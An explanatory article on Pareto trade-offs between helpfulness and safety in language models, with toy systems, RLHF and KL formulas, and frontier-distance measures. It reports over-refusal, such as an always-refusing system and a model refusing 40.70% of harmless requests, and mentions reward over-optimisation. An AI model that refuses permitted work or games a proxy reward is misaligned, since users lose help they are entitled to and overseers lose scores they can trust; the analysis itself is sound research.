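# Pareto trade-offs among alignment objectives and how to estimate a system's distance from the frontier

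## What a Pareto frontier is and what it means for an AI system to fall short of it

An option is on the Pareto frontier of a set if every option in the set that does better on one objective does worse on another. An objective is a quantity used to judge the options, such as a car's price or fuel consumption. Engineers and economists have long used the idea, and AI researchers now apply it to language models, which people want to be helpful, to refuse dangerous requests and to keep the abilities they had before safety training. A model falls short of the frontier if it could do better on at least one of these objectives without doing worse on the others. Its distance to the frontier measures how much better it could do.

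The objectives conflict even on ordinary requests. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity expert who asks a model for vulnerability-analysis code, which looks for weaknesses in software. The code would help the expert, but it would equally help an intruder who typed the same words, and refusing the request would stop the intruder but fail the expert. According to the paper, training towards a single score often leads to too much refusal or to unsafe compliance, and the usual tests of single responses do not measure whether the model asked what authorisation the expert had.

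Annotators can record the conflict if they judge each objective separately. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), they ranked two responses to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, as in the paper's example, the fuller and better organised response should rank higher on helpfulness, and the refusal that mentions the legal risks should rank higher on harmlessness. Harder cases are pairs of requests that share a topic and differ only in what the person intends. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses such pairs to define the boundary of refusal. An ideal model would refuse the harmful request in each pair and answer the other. Training on refusals makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests, but it can also make the model refuse harmless requests on the same topic.

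Evaluators therefore often track two error rates, the over-refusal rate (the share of harmless requests that a model refuses) and the harmful-compliance rate (the share of harmful requests that it carries out). The two rates cover different requests, so a model could in principle score zero on both. Any trade-off between them must come from what the model can tell apart and how people trained it. If the expert and the intruder send only the same text, no model can answer one and refuse the other, and the best it can do is ask for more information.

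### Dominance, the feasible set and the frontier

Suppose an evaluator scores every system on k objectives, each scaled so that higher is better, and writes the scores of a system as x = (x₁, …, xₖ). Then x dominates y when

xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every objective i, and xⱼ > yⱼ for at least one objective j.

In words, the dominating system is at least as good on everything and better on something. The feasible set F contains every combination of scores attainable with what one holds fixed, for instance the data, the compute, the training method and the base model (the model as it stands before the alignment step under study). The Pareto frontier is the undominated part of it:

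P = { x in F : no y in F dominates x }.

Five invented systems, scored from 0 to 100 on helpfulness and on safety, show how this works.

| System | Helpfulness | Safety | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | none |
| B | 80 | 80 | none |
| C | 60 | 90 | none |
| D | 70 | 70 | B |
| E | 65 | 80 | B |

B dominates D because it scores ten points higher on each objective. It also dominates E, because it ties on safety and is fifteen points more helpful. A, B and C are undominated, since in any pair of them each system scores higher on one objective. Dominance doesn't rank A against B, or D against E. If these five are the only systems anyone has built and tested, A, B and C make up the attained frontier, meaning the undominated results so far. The Pareto frontier itself may lie further out.

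Ties like the one between B and E can affect published results. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audits 21 language models and places a model on the frontier if no other evaluated model has both a lower over-refusal rate and a lower harmful-compliance rate. Read literally, this test excludes a model only if a rival is better on both rates, so E would pass. Ties are plausible in the audit because several of its models have harmful-compliance rates close to zero. The audit's frontier is also an attained one, in the terms used here, because it describes 21 existing models and leaves open what someone could build.

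### A dominated system and a badly placed one

A system can disappoint in two quite different ways, and the example separates them. D and E are inferior however one weighs the objectives. Put a weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, and add up. B scores 80 whatever w is. A scores 60 + 30w and C scores 90 − 30w, so A comes first when w is above two thirds, C when it is below one third, and B in between. D always scores 70, and E scores 80 − 15w, which is less than 80 as soon as helpfulness counts for anything. People who disagree about the value of safety will disagree about A, B and C, but they can all agree to replace D with B. (They can if the two objectives cover everything they care about. Should D cost half as much to run as B, and should someone add cost as a third objective, B no longer dominates it.)

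A system that refuses every request would score (0, 100). None of the five systems reaches 100 on safety, so none dominates it, and it joins the attained frontier even though it is useless. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about an assistant that answers all questions with "I don't know". The refusing system has the highest weighted sum only when helpfulness gets less than a seventh of the weight. Its fault is its position on the frontier, which better training methods alone do not correct. Somebody has to decide how much helpfulness a point of safety is worth, and people disagree about that.

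Both faults can occur together. In the audit of 21 models, Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, but still carried out 11.70% of the harmful ones. No model in the audit refused more harmless requests, and several carried out almost no harmful ones, so those models dominate Airavata. Despite its high refusal rate, it does not even reach the position of the always-refusing system, which carries out no harmful requests.

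A single average hides all this. A and C both average 75, though one is helpful but risky and the other is safe but unhelpful. Bao and colleagues object to scalar scores because a single number does not show whether a model kept its safety by giving up usefulness or gained usefulness by breaking a constraint. They add that a weighted sum can miss parts of the frontier. For example, none of the five systems dominates a system at (68, 84), but C has a higher weighted sum whenever w is below three sevenths, and B does whenever w is above one quarter. Together these ranges cover every possible weight, so someone who searched for good systems only by trying different weights would never pick the system at (68, 84).

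### How alignment training moves a model

Most estimates of the frontier consider what further training can produce from one base model. The standard form of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect people's preferences between alternative responses and use them to train a reward model, which scores any response as people would judge it. Third, they have the language model write responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

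The score is a proxy reward: it stands in for what people want and matches it only roughly. When developers optimise against it too hard, the responses can deteriorate even though the reward model rates them highly. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well and arrives at badly wrong answers. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they measure the movement by KL divergence:

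D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model, respectively, give to a response x. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when the trained model favours responses that were unlikely under the starting model. Suppose the starting model refuses some borderline request half the time and the trained model refuses it nine times in ten. If refusing and answering are the only two responses, the divergence is about 0.37 in natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.51. This asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance, although people in the field often call it one.

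RLHF then maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small one lets it move further to increase the reward. Lambert describes much of the research as a study of how to use a "KL budget", meaning how much reward the model can gain for a given amount of divergence.

Best-of-n sampling gets some of the same effect without training the language model. The model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The selected responses follow a different distribution from the model's original responses, so one can compute their KL divergence from the original model and compare best-of-n with RLHF on the same scale.

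### Where the terms come from

Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist, used the concept to study economic efficiency and the distribution of income. An allocation of goods is Pareto efficient when nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Pareto called such allocations optimal, which is a little misleading, since there are usually many of them and some are grossly unequal. Similarly, a model that always refuses can be Pareto optimal and still be undesirable.

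Research on language models settled on its vocabulary in 2021 and 2022, and the experiments behind it used models much weaker than current ones. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and wrote that the best behaviour would involve a compromise between the three. They also measured how much capability is lost through alignment, the "alignment tax", by placing fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant before each task. With this prompt, smaller models got worse at writing Python code, while models of 13 billion and 52 billion parameters got better. On Lambada, a test of language modelling, the prompt slightly reduced performance at every size.

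A few months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the same laboratory, Anthropic, documented the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers compared responses for helpfulness in one set of conversations and for harm in another, and the researchers trained reward models on mixtures of the two sets. A reward model trained on one set alone did significantly worse than chance on the other. Some early assistants answered any expression of displeasure by recommending therapy or other professional help. The researchers thought training had pushed too far toward harmlessness and not far enough toward helpfulness, because a reply such as "I can't answer that" probably suffices for a very good harmlessness score and is easier to learn than being useful. Raising the share of helpfulness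 prompts partly fixed the problem.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) supports this finding. It compared reward models trained for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both, and concluded that optimising the two objectives together still creates tension inside the reward model. But the models trained on harmlessness did better than those trained on helpfulness on adversarial tests of helpfulness, which penalise answers that look helpful but are imprecise or wrong. Whether the two objectives conflict therefore depends partly on how helpfulness is measured.

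### What "feasible" holds fixed

A claim that a system lies on the frontier, or ten points short of it, means little unless we know what the feasible set holds fixed. The base model is one factor that matters. When Bai and colleagues applied the same RLHF procedure to models of several sizes, the small ones lost accuracy on a broad group of language tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tests without worked examples in the prompt and held level on tests with them. Bai and colleagues note a possible confound, since models of the largest size had generated the responses that people compared. Still, a developer who had measured only the small models would have drawn a frontier on which every gain in alignment reduces capability, and would have been wrong about the larger ones.

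If training produces a bonus, improving a model on both alignment and capability, the new model dominates the old one, so the old one was not on the frontier.

The training method also affects the trade-off. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced later in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own responses using written principles, and an AI system judges harmlessness in place of crowdworkers. The team compared the resulting assistants with ones trained on human feedback, all with 52 billion parameters, by asking crowdworkers which responses they preferred. The older assistants traded helpfulness against harmlessness, and the new ones were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. However, the crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, which probably widened the gap because Constitutional AI was designed to avoid evasion.

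How to describe that result depends on the feasible set. If the set includes only assistants trained by RLHF with human labels, the older assistants may have been on the Pareto frontier, and Constitutional AI moved it outwards. If the set includes assistants trained by any method that works on a model of that size, the older assistants were short of the Pareto frontier, which stayed where it was while Constitutional AI moved the attained frontier closer to it. Both descriptions are correct. An estimate of distance has to state which feasible set it uses, because the same assistant can be on the frontier of the narrower set and well short of the frontier of the wider one.

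The attained frontier is still moving. *PolicyAlign* (2026) reports a training method, tested on three base models, that reduced the success rate of attacks to 0% on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Rival training methods made models much less willing to answer harmless questions that look unsafe, while the new method had a smaller effect. The developers ran these comparisons themselves and chose the rivals. Because the rate is already 0%, measuring further progress on that objective for these models will require tests other than AdvBench.

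### Why the frontier can only be bracketed

Nobody can observe the Pareto frontier directly, because it depends on every system that someone could build under the stated conditions, including those nobody has tried. But one can narrow down its position from two sides.

Existing results give an inner bound on the frontier. Any result someone has attained is feasible, so the true frontier passes through the attained results or beyond them, and distances measured to the attained frontier can be too small. Suppose the five systems in the example share a base model and a budget, and a new team working under the same conditions produces a system at (85, 85). B, which had no measurable shortfall before, is now five points short on each objective. D's measured shortfall grows from ten points to fifteen, although D has not changed. The system that refuses everything is probably short of the frontier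 too. A model that did simple arithmetic and refused everything else would be just as safe and slightly more helpful, so it would dominate the always-refusing system, which is on the attained frontier only because nobody in the example has built such a model.

The results of several training runs can look like a Pareto frontier even when better results are possible. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents, meaning models that act through software tools, in several configurations. The results fell near a single line, with more safety going together with less helpfulness (R² = 0.77), and training for both at once gave another point near that line. The line is probably not the limit of what is possible, because some of the models represented in the training data scored high on both objectives. They did so with a simple strategy, which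 was to use the tools to gather information and then offer the user clear options without acting directly. The trained agents were probably capable of this too, although no configuration clearly got them there.

A theoretical upper bound on the frontier is a level that no system of a certain kind can exceed, but there is no guarantee that any system can reach it. Suppose a theorem limits the sum of helpfulness and safety to 180 for the base model in the example. B has a sum of 160, so the theorem leaves at most 20 points of possible improvement. If no training could get the sum above 170, B can improve by at most 10 points, and measuring to the bound overstates its distance from the frontier. The crudest bound is the top of the scale, (100, 100), which is the same for every model and so gives no information about where a particular model's frontier lies.

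Tighter bounds require relating reward to something measurable. Bai and colleagues noticed that during much of RLHF, reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. They conjectured that this relationship might give an upper limit on the reward attainable at each divergence.

The true distance lies between the two measurements if the scores are accurate. A lucky run on a small benchmark, or a judge that overrates fluent answers, can make a system appear better than it is, and the inner bound is then unreliable. When the scores are accurate, the gap between the bounds shows how much uncertainty remains about the frontier's position. The gap closes only at points where some system reaches the theoretical limit, and there the frontier's position is certain.

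## Ways to express distance to the frontier as a number

After choosing a frontier, an evaluator still has to choose how to measure distance to it, and the result depends heavily on that choice. The five systems in the previous section have helpfulness and safety scores of A (90, 60), B (80, 80), C (60, 90), D (70, 70) and E (65, 80). System D falls short of the attained frontier of A, B and C by 10 points, 14.1 points or 14.3 per cent, depending on the measure. System E falls short by 15 points on one measure and by zero on another. Economists devised some of these measures to compare producers, and researchers in multi-objective optimisation devised others to compare algorithms that search for good trade-offs.

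### Proportional expansion

The oldest measure is the largest factor by which one could multiply all of a system's scores and still have a feasible result:

η(x) = max { η : ηx is in F }.

Gérard Debreu (1951) and Michael Farrell (1957) introduced this measure for firms. They defined it as the smallest fraction to which a firm could cut all its inputs and still produce the same output. This is essentially the inverse of a distance function that Ronald Shephard had defined (Briec 2021, *From Utility Functions and Generalized Means to Distance Functions*). For test scores, one instead finds the largest factor η by which all outputs could be expanded. Then 1/η, which is Shephard's distance function for outputs, gives an efficiency between 0 and 1. Each of B's scores is 80/70 ≈ 1.143 times D's, so D has an efficiency of 70/80 = 0.875.

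The calculation requires some assumption about which results are feasible besides the observed ones. The most cautious assumption is that if a result is attainable, so is anything worse. It is a mild one for language models, since a developer can always spoil some of a model's answers. The feasible set is then

F = { x : x ≤ xⱼ on every objective, for some observed system j },

which economists call the free disposal hull. With two objectives its edge is a staircase with outer corners at A, B and C.

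E lies on the horizontal step of this staircase that runs left from B. Any expansion of E would need a safety score above 80, and only C scores that high, but C is less helpful than E. So η is 1 and the measured distance is zero, even though B scores 15 points higher on helpfulness and the same on safety. Economists call such a point weakly efficient because no feasible point beats it on every objective at once, even though another point dominates it.

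### Mixtures and data envelopment analysis

Suppose a developer sends each request at random either to B or to C. If the scores are averages over requests, the combination scores somewhere on the straight line between the two. Adding all such mixtures to the free disposal hull gives a larger feasible set, with a convex frontier in place of the staircase. Data envelopment analysis, a standard method for comparing hospitals, banks and other organisations, measures proportional expansion against this set by solving a linear programme for each system:

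maximise η
subject to Σⱼ λⱼxᵢⱼ ≥ ηxᵢ₀ for every objective i,
Σⱼ λⱼ = 1, and λⱼ ≥ 0 for every system j.

Here xᵢⱼ is the score of system j on objective i, the subscript 0 marks the system under assessment, and λⱼ is the share of system j in the mixture. For E, the solution is a mixture of 7/15 B and 8/15 C, which scores (69.3, 85.3), or 1.067 times E's scores on both objectives. D's result stays at 1.143. If every λⱼ has to be 0 or 1, the programme measures against the free disposal hull instead (Bolós, Benítez and Coll-Serrano, 2025, *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR*).

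The full method also has inputs, such as staff or money, and requires the mixture to use no more of each input than the system under assessment. *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis* (Zhou, Zachariah and colleagues, 2022) applied it to 14 language models, with training time and number of parameters among the possible inputs and test performance as an output. The earliest version of the programme, from 1978, left out the condition that the shares add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that doubling all inputs doubles all outputs. Zhou and colleagues considered this a problem for language models because they expected diminishing returns from more training. They also warned that the choice of inputs and outputs is subjective.

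Mixtures only partly solve the problem with E. A system at (50, 90) would still have η = 1, because no mixture is safer than 90, even though C is just as safe and ten points more helpful. Analysts therefore solve a second programme, which holds η at its best value and finds the largest remaining gain on any objective. For the system at (50, 90), that gain is ten points of helpfulness. An evaluator who publishes only η from the first programme will describe some dominated systems as efficient.

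Whether to count mixtures depends on the use. The averages are correct for a user who sends each request once. But an intruder who can resend a refused request will eventually reach the less safe of the two systems, so the mixture's real safety is below its average. Mixtures also don't count if the feasible set contains only single models. The choice determines whether the system at (68, 84) is dominated. None of the five dominates it, and no weighted sum selects it, but a mixture of B and C scores (68, 86) and does dominate it. Both hulls also ignore sampling error in the scores.

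### Moving in a chosen direction

Proportional expansion moves a system along the ray from the origin through its own scores. The directional distance function lets the evaluator choose another direction g:

D(x; g) = max { δ : x + δg is in F }.

David Luenberger introduced the idea in consumer theory as a "benefit function", and Robert Chambers, Yangho Chung and Rolf Färe gave it its present name in the 1990s. If g is the system's own score vector, δ equals η − 1, so proportional expansion is a special case.

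With g = (1, 1), which adds equal numbers of points to both objectives, D is 10 points from the staircase and E is 0. Counting mixtures leaves D at 10 but puts E 5 points from its target of (70, 85). With g = (1, 0), which improves helpfulness alone, E is 15 points short on either version of the frontier. With g = (0, 1), E is 0 points short of the staircase and 7.5 short of the mixtures. All of these distances are correct, so a published directional distance has to include its direction, and a reader who cares mostly about safety may want a different direction. Briec stresses that a directional distance of zero does not establish that a system is undominated.

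One remedy is to let each objective improve by its own amount and take the average:

G(x) = max { (δ₁ + … + δₖ)/k : x + δ is in F, every δᵢ ≥ 0 }.

This average gain is 10 for D and 7.5 for E, since B is 15 points better than E on one objective and equal on the other. It is zero only for undominated systems. It is based on a measure that Rolf Färe and Knox Lovell proposed in 1978 because the Debreu–Farrell measure could score a dominated firm as efficient. Robert Russell found, however, that their measure is not always continuous. The staircase gives a simple example of a jump. A system at (80, 50) has an average gain of 15, because B matches its helpfulness and is 30 points safer. At (80.1, 50), B no longer dominates it and the best remaining comparison is with A, so the average gain drops by a third, to 9.95.

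### Distance to the nearest frontier system

Other measures compare a system with each member p of the frontier and keep the closest. The additive epsilon indicator, in the version that *MOON-RL* (2026) uses for single points, is

ε(x) = min over p of maxᵢ (pᵢ − xᵢ).

This is the number of points one must add to every score before the system matches or beats some frontier system on every objective. D needs 10 points to match or beat B. E also needs 10, to match or beat C, which is five points less helpful than E. Taking the maximum over p of the minimum over i instead gives the directional distance to the staircase along (1, 1), which is 0 for E.

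A positive ε therefore doesn't prove that anything dominates the system. The system at (68, 84) has ε = 6 because adding six points would bring it level with C on safety, yet none of the five dominates it. *MOON-RL*, which plots −ε, interprets a positive ε as a sign that the closest baseline design dominates the point. E is a counterexample because its closest baseline is C, which doesn't dominate it.

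Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance to the nearest frontier system:

d(x) = min over p of √Σᵢ (pᵢ − xᵢ)².

D is 14.1 points from B, and E is 11.2 points from C. This measure has a worse defect than the others because it can place a system closer to the frontier than one that dominates it. For example, a sixth system at (60, 80) would be as safe as E and five points less helpful, but only 10 points from C. The error arises because the formula counts E's extra helpfulness as distance from C. In 2015, Hisao Ishibuchi and colleagues proposed a correction that ignores every objective on which a system is already ahead of the frontier system it is compared with. The corrected distance is 10 for both systems, so the sixth system no longer ranks ahead of E, though it still ties with it.

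### Measures for a set of systems

A developer often has several models to offer, or several versions of one model, and wants to know how well the whole set covers the frontier. Inverted generational distance takes each point r of a reference frontier R, finds the closest member of the set S, and averages the distances:

IGD(S) = (1/|R|) Σ_r min over s in S of ‖r − s‖.

Suppose one developer has built only D and E. The distances from A, B and C to the nearer of the two are 22.4, 14.1 and 11.2, and their average is 15.9.

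The measured distance depends on how the reference points are spread, which is a serious problem when those points are just the systems people have tested. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) gives an example in which every solution lies on one straight frontier. One set covers the frontier from end to end and has a distance of 1.41, while a rival set has a distance of 2.12. Adding a third set, with solutions close to the rival's, puts more reference points in that region. The rival's distance then falls to 1.72 and the first set's rises to 1.82, so their ranking reverses although neither set has changed. The same could happen with language models if several companies released models with similar trade-offs.

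Hypervolume, which Eckart Zitzler and Lothar Thiele proposed in the late 1990s, avoids averaging over reference points. It is the size of the region that a set dominates, down to a fixed reference point r:

HV(S) = volume of { z : r ≤ z ≤ s for some s in S }.

With two objectives this is an area. For A, B and C, measured from (0, 0), one can cut the region into vertical strips. Between helpfulness 0 and 60 the region reaches up to a safety of 90, between 60 and 80 it reaches 80, and between 80 and 90 it reaches 60:

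60 × 90 + 20 × 80 + 10 × 60 = 7,600.

A, B and C together cover 7,600. D and E together cover 5,550, or 73 per cent of that. Adding D or E to A, B and C does not increase the total, because they already dominate every point that D and E dominate.

If one set strictly dominates another, its hypervolume is always higher. In *The Hypervolume Indicator*, Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020) attribute the indicator's popularity largely to this property, which they found only in measures based on hypervolume. *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (2023) adds that the guarantee holds only if every member of the set beats the reference point. The system that refuses everything, at (0, 100), does not meet this condition when the reference point is (0, 0). None of the other four systems dominates it, but its region has no width, so it adds nothing to the hypervolume.

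The choice of reference point can also reverse a ranking. From (0, 0), the pair A and C covers 7,200 and B alone covers 6,400. A common method, described in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), sets the reference point on each objective a tenth of the range below the worst score among the undominated systems. For A, B and C this gives (57, 57), from which B alone covers 529 and the pair only 189. Adding the always-refusing system, which is useless, moves the reference point to (−9, 56) and puts the pair ahead again, by 2,466 to 2,136, although neither total includes the area that system covers.

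Authors often omit the reference point from their papers. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* reviewed 48 studies that used hypervolume and found no reference point in 23 of them.

### Changing the units

The 0 to 100 scale for safety is arbitrary. The table shows what happens to D and E if the evaluator reports safety out of 10 and changes nothing else. The last column shows the result of the other test, which checks whether a system that dominates another always gets a better value.

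| Measure | D | E | D, safety out of 10 | E, safety out of 10 | Value for a dominating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional expansion, staircase | 1.143 | 1.000 | 1.143 | 1.000 | better or equal |
| Proportional expansion, mixtures | 1.143 | 1.067 | 1.143 | 1.067 | better or equal |
| Directional distance along (1, 1), staircase | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | better or equal |
| Average gain, staircase | 10 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | always better |
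| Additive epsilon | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 | better or equal |
| Euclidean distance | 14.1 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 5.1 | sometimes worse |

Proportional expansion is unaffected by a change of units. Average gain behaved best under dominance, but changing the units reverses its ranking of D and E, moving D from further from the frontier than E to closer. Hypervolume shrinks from 7,600 to 760, but the order of any two sets stays the same as long as the evaluator also rescales the reference point. Inverted generational distance averages Euclidean distances, so it has the same problem with units as they do.

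Evaluators can fix most of these measures by dividing the scores on each objective by a fixed amount. These amounts could be improvements that users would consider equally valuable. Dividing by the range of observed scores is easier but less stable. Helpfulness ranges over 30 points among A, B and C, but including the always-refusing system would widen the range to 90. Evaluators can also divide each gain by the system's own score, as in one of the models that Bolós and colleagues describe. The average gain is then 14.3 per cent for D and 11.5 per cent for E, whatever the units.

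Percentages of this kind still depend on which point on the scale counts as zero. If the evaluator reports error rates instead of scores, D errs 30 per cent of the time on each objective and B 20 per cent. Matching B would raise D's scores by a seventh but cut its errors by a third. Systems can also rank differently on the two measures. A system that scores 50 on every objective when 60 is feasible could raise its scores by 20 per cent and cut its errors by a fifth. One that scores 90 when 95 is feasible could raise its scores by less than 6 per cent but halve its errors, so it is closer to the frontier by score and farther from it by error rate. Many current models comply with very few harmful requests, so for them the choice between scores and error rates can matter more than the choice of formula.

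### Rankings and Elo-type ratings

Scores that only rank the systems carry even less information, because any relabelling that keeps the order is equally valid. Ranks are enough to establish dominance, but it is meaningless to say that a system improved its rank by 14 per cent. Even a difference of two ranks may reflect a large or tiny difference in performance, depending on how many similar systems are in the list.

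An Elo-type rating, which researchers fit to the results of pairwise comparisons between assistants, is richer than a ranking but still has no natural zero. In the usual version the probability that a system wins against another is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is its lead in rating points. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 1,000 to every rating changes none of its predictions. It does change every ratio. A rise from 200 to 300 is an expansion by half, and after the shift the same rise, from 1,200 to 1,300, is an expansion by a twelfth. A proportional distance would therefore depend on an arbitrary starting value. A directional distance in rating points does have a meaning, since a lead of 100 points always corresponds to winning about 64 per cent of comparisons.

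Averaging Elo ratings doesn't give the rating of a mixture of systems either. If each request is equally likely to go to a system rated 1,000 or one rated 1,400, the mixture wins about 70 per cent of the time against an opponent rated 1,000. That corresponds to a rating of about 1,151, not the average of 1,200. Data envelopment analysis on Elo ratings would therefore assign the mixture a higher rating than it achieves.

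### The ideal corner

The highest helpfulness among the five systems is 90 and so is the highest safety, but no system has both. The point (90, 90) is the ideal corner of the attained frontier, and it is infeasible even with mixtures of systems. Distance to this corner differs from distance to the frontier. A and C are on the frontier, yet each is 30 points from the corner in a straight line, while the dominated systems D and E are closer to it, at 28.3 and 26.9 points.

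The confusion can arise from applying a formula designed for sets to a single system. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the additive epsilon indicator of a set as the smallest ε such that, for every point on the frontier, some member of the set is at most ε worse on each objective. If the set has only one member, that member must be within ε of both A's helpfulness and C's safety, so the indicator measures its largest gap to the ideal corner on any objective. The formula gives B a value of 10, although B is on the frontier.

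Adding up separate improvements leads to the same mistake. The system at (60, 80) could gain 20 points of helpfulness without losing safety, as B shows, or 10 points of safety without losing helpfulness, as C shows. An evaluator who reported both gains together would describe a system at (80, 90), which no one has built and no mixture of the five can match. B is the closest of the five to the ideal corner, so someone who wants a balanced system may prefer it, but its remaining distance of 14.1 points is not evidence that better training could improve it.

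## Tracing a frontier by training one model many ways

To find out which trade-offs a base model allows, researchers usually train several copies of it, each with a different weighting of the objectives, such as 80 per cent helpfulness and 20 per cent harmlessness for one copy and 65 and 35 for another. They score all the copies on the same test prompts and discard any copy that another one dominates. The remaining copies form an attained frontier for that base model, training method and budget. Five weightings give at most five points, so a smooth curve through them is a guess about models that nobody has trained. The selection also favours lucky scores, so testing the remaining copies again on fresh prompts gives a fairer estimate of their performance.

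### Weighted sums, constraints and worst gaps

A training algorithm needs one number to maximise, and scalarisation means turning several objectives into that number. The usual choice is a weighted sum. With a reward model rᵢ for each objective, RLHF then aims to

maximise E[ w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₖrₖ(x, y) ] − β D(π‖π₀).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response from the model π in training, and π₀ is the model before RLHF. The weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1, and β sets the strength of the KL divergence penalty. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this multi-objective RLHF, or MORLHF, in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*. It takes one training run per weighting.

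If training could set the probability of every response freely, the best model would have a simple form, which Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) state in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp( S(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

S is the weighted sum of the rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response becomes more likely as S rises, and the increase is steeper when β is small.

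A developer who can name an acceptable level of harm may prefer a constraint to a weight. *Safe RLHF* maximises the expected helpfulness reward, again with a KL penalty, on condition that the expected cost E[c] stays at or below a limit, where c is a learned measure of harm. With the limit at zero, the method works on

L(π, λ) = E[r] − λE[c] − β D(π‖π₀), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrange multiplier λ acts as a weight on harmlessness that is adjusted automatically during training. Training alternates between two updates. The first changes the model to increase L at the current λ. The second raises λ if the average cost is above the limit and lowers it if the average cost is below the limit, but never takes λ below zero. Repeating the procedure with different limits traces a frontier.

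The two updates can keep circling the solution without reaching it. Li, Ju and Shroff show this with a simple problem in which one player picks a number a to maximise ab and the other picks b to minimise it. The solution is a = b = 0, but if both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, their distance from it grows by about 0.5 per cent per step. The average over all steps can still converge, but that is little help to a developer who deploys the last version. Their method predicts the next update and corrects for it. They prove that the last version converges to the optimum if training can choose any response probabilities, and to a neighbourhood of it for neural networks.

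Chebyshev scalarisation, the third form, minimises the worst weighted gap to an ideal point z:

minimise maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ),

where Jᵢ is the model's average score on objective i. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) places it in one family with the weighted sum. If one raises each weighted gap to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root, p = 1 gives the weighted sum and the limit of very large p gives the Chebyshev form. The ideal point is usually unknown in reinforcement learning. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a test suite for reinforcement learning on resource allocation, uses a running estimate of it.

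### A system that no weighted sum selects

This example adds a system F, which scores 72 on helpfulness and 83 on safety, to B and C from the earlier example. The table gives each system's weighted sum, with weight w on helpfulness, and its worst gap to the ideal point (80, 90) under equal weights.

| System | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | Worst weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 5 |
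| C | 60 | 90 | 90 − 30w | 10 |
| F | 72 | 83 | 83 − 11w | 4 |

Neither B nor C dominates F. But like the system at (68, 84) in the first section, F never has the highest weighted sum, because it beats B only if w is below 3/11 (about 0.27) and C only if w is above 7/19 (about 0.37). The Chebyshev form selects F whenever the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.26 and 0.56, which includes equal weights. Requiring a safety score of at least 83 and then choosing the most helpful system also selects F.

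The common claim that linear weights cannot reach the whole frontier is based on examples of this kind. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, states generally that weighted sums find only the parts of a frontier that curve outwards, while the Chebyshev form can also find the parts that curve inwards. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the claim to language models in *ParetoHqD*. They point out that when the whole frontier curves inwards, only its two ends ever have the highest weighted sum.

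Now suppose the developer answers 60 per cent of requests with B and 40 per cent with C, chosen at random. The average scores are

0.6 × (80, 80) + 0.4 × (60, 90) = (72, 84).

This mixture matches F on helpfulness and scores one point higher on safety. If the feasible set includes such mixtures, F is dominated and the weighted sum correctly excluded it.

The same reasoning rules out every dent, because a feasible set that includes all mixtures cannot curve inwards. At any point on the edge of such a set, some straight line touches the set without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives weights for which that point is optimal. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states the result for reinforcement learning: when policies may randomise, linear weights find all the Pareto-optimal ones. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026)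 describes the attainable set for one class of step-by-step decision problems as a flat-sided body whose corners are deterministic policies, with mixtures of those policies filling in the rest. A cap on KL divergence doesn't bring the dents back, because a mixture's divergence from the base model is never more than the average of its components' divergences.

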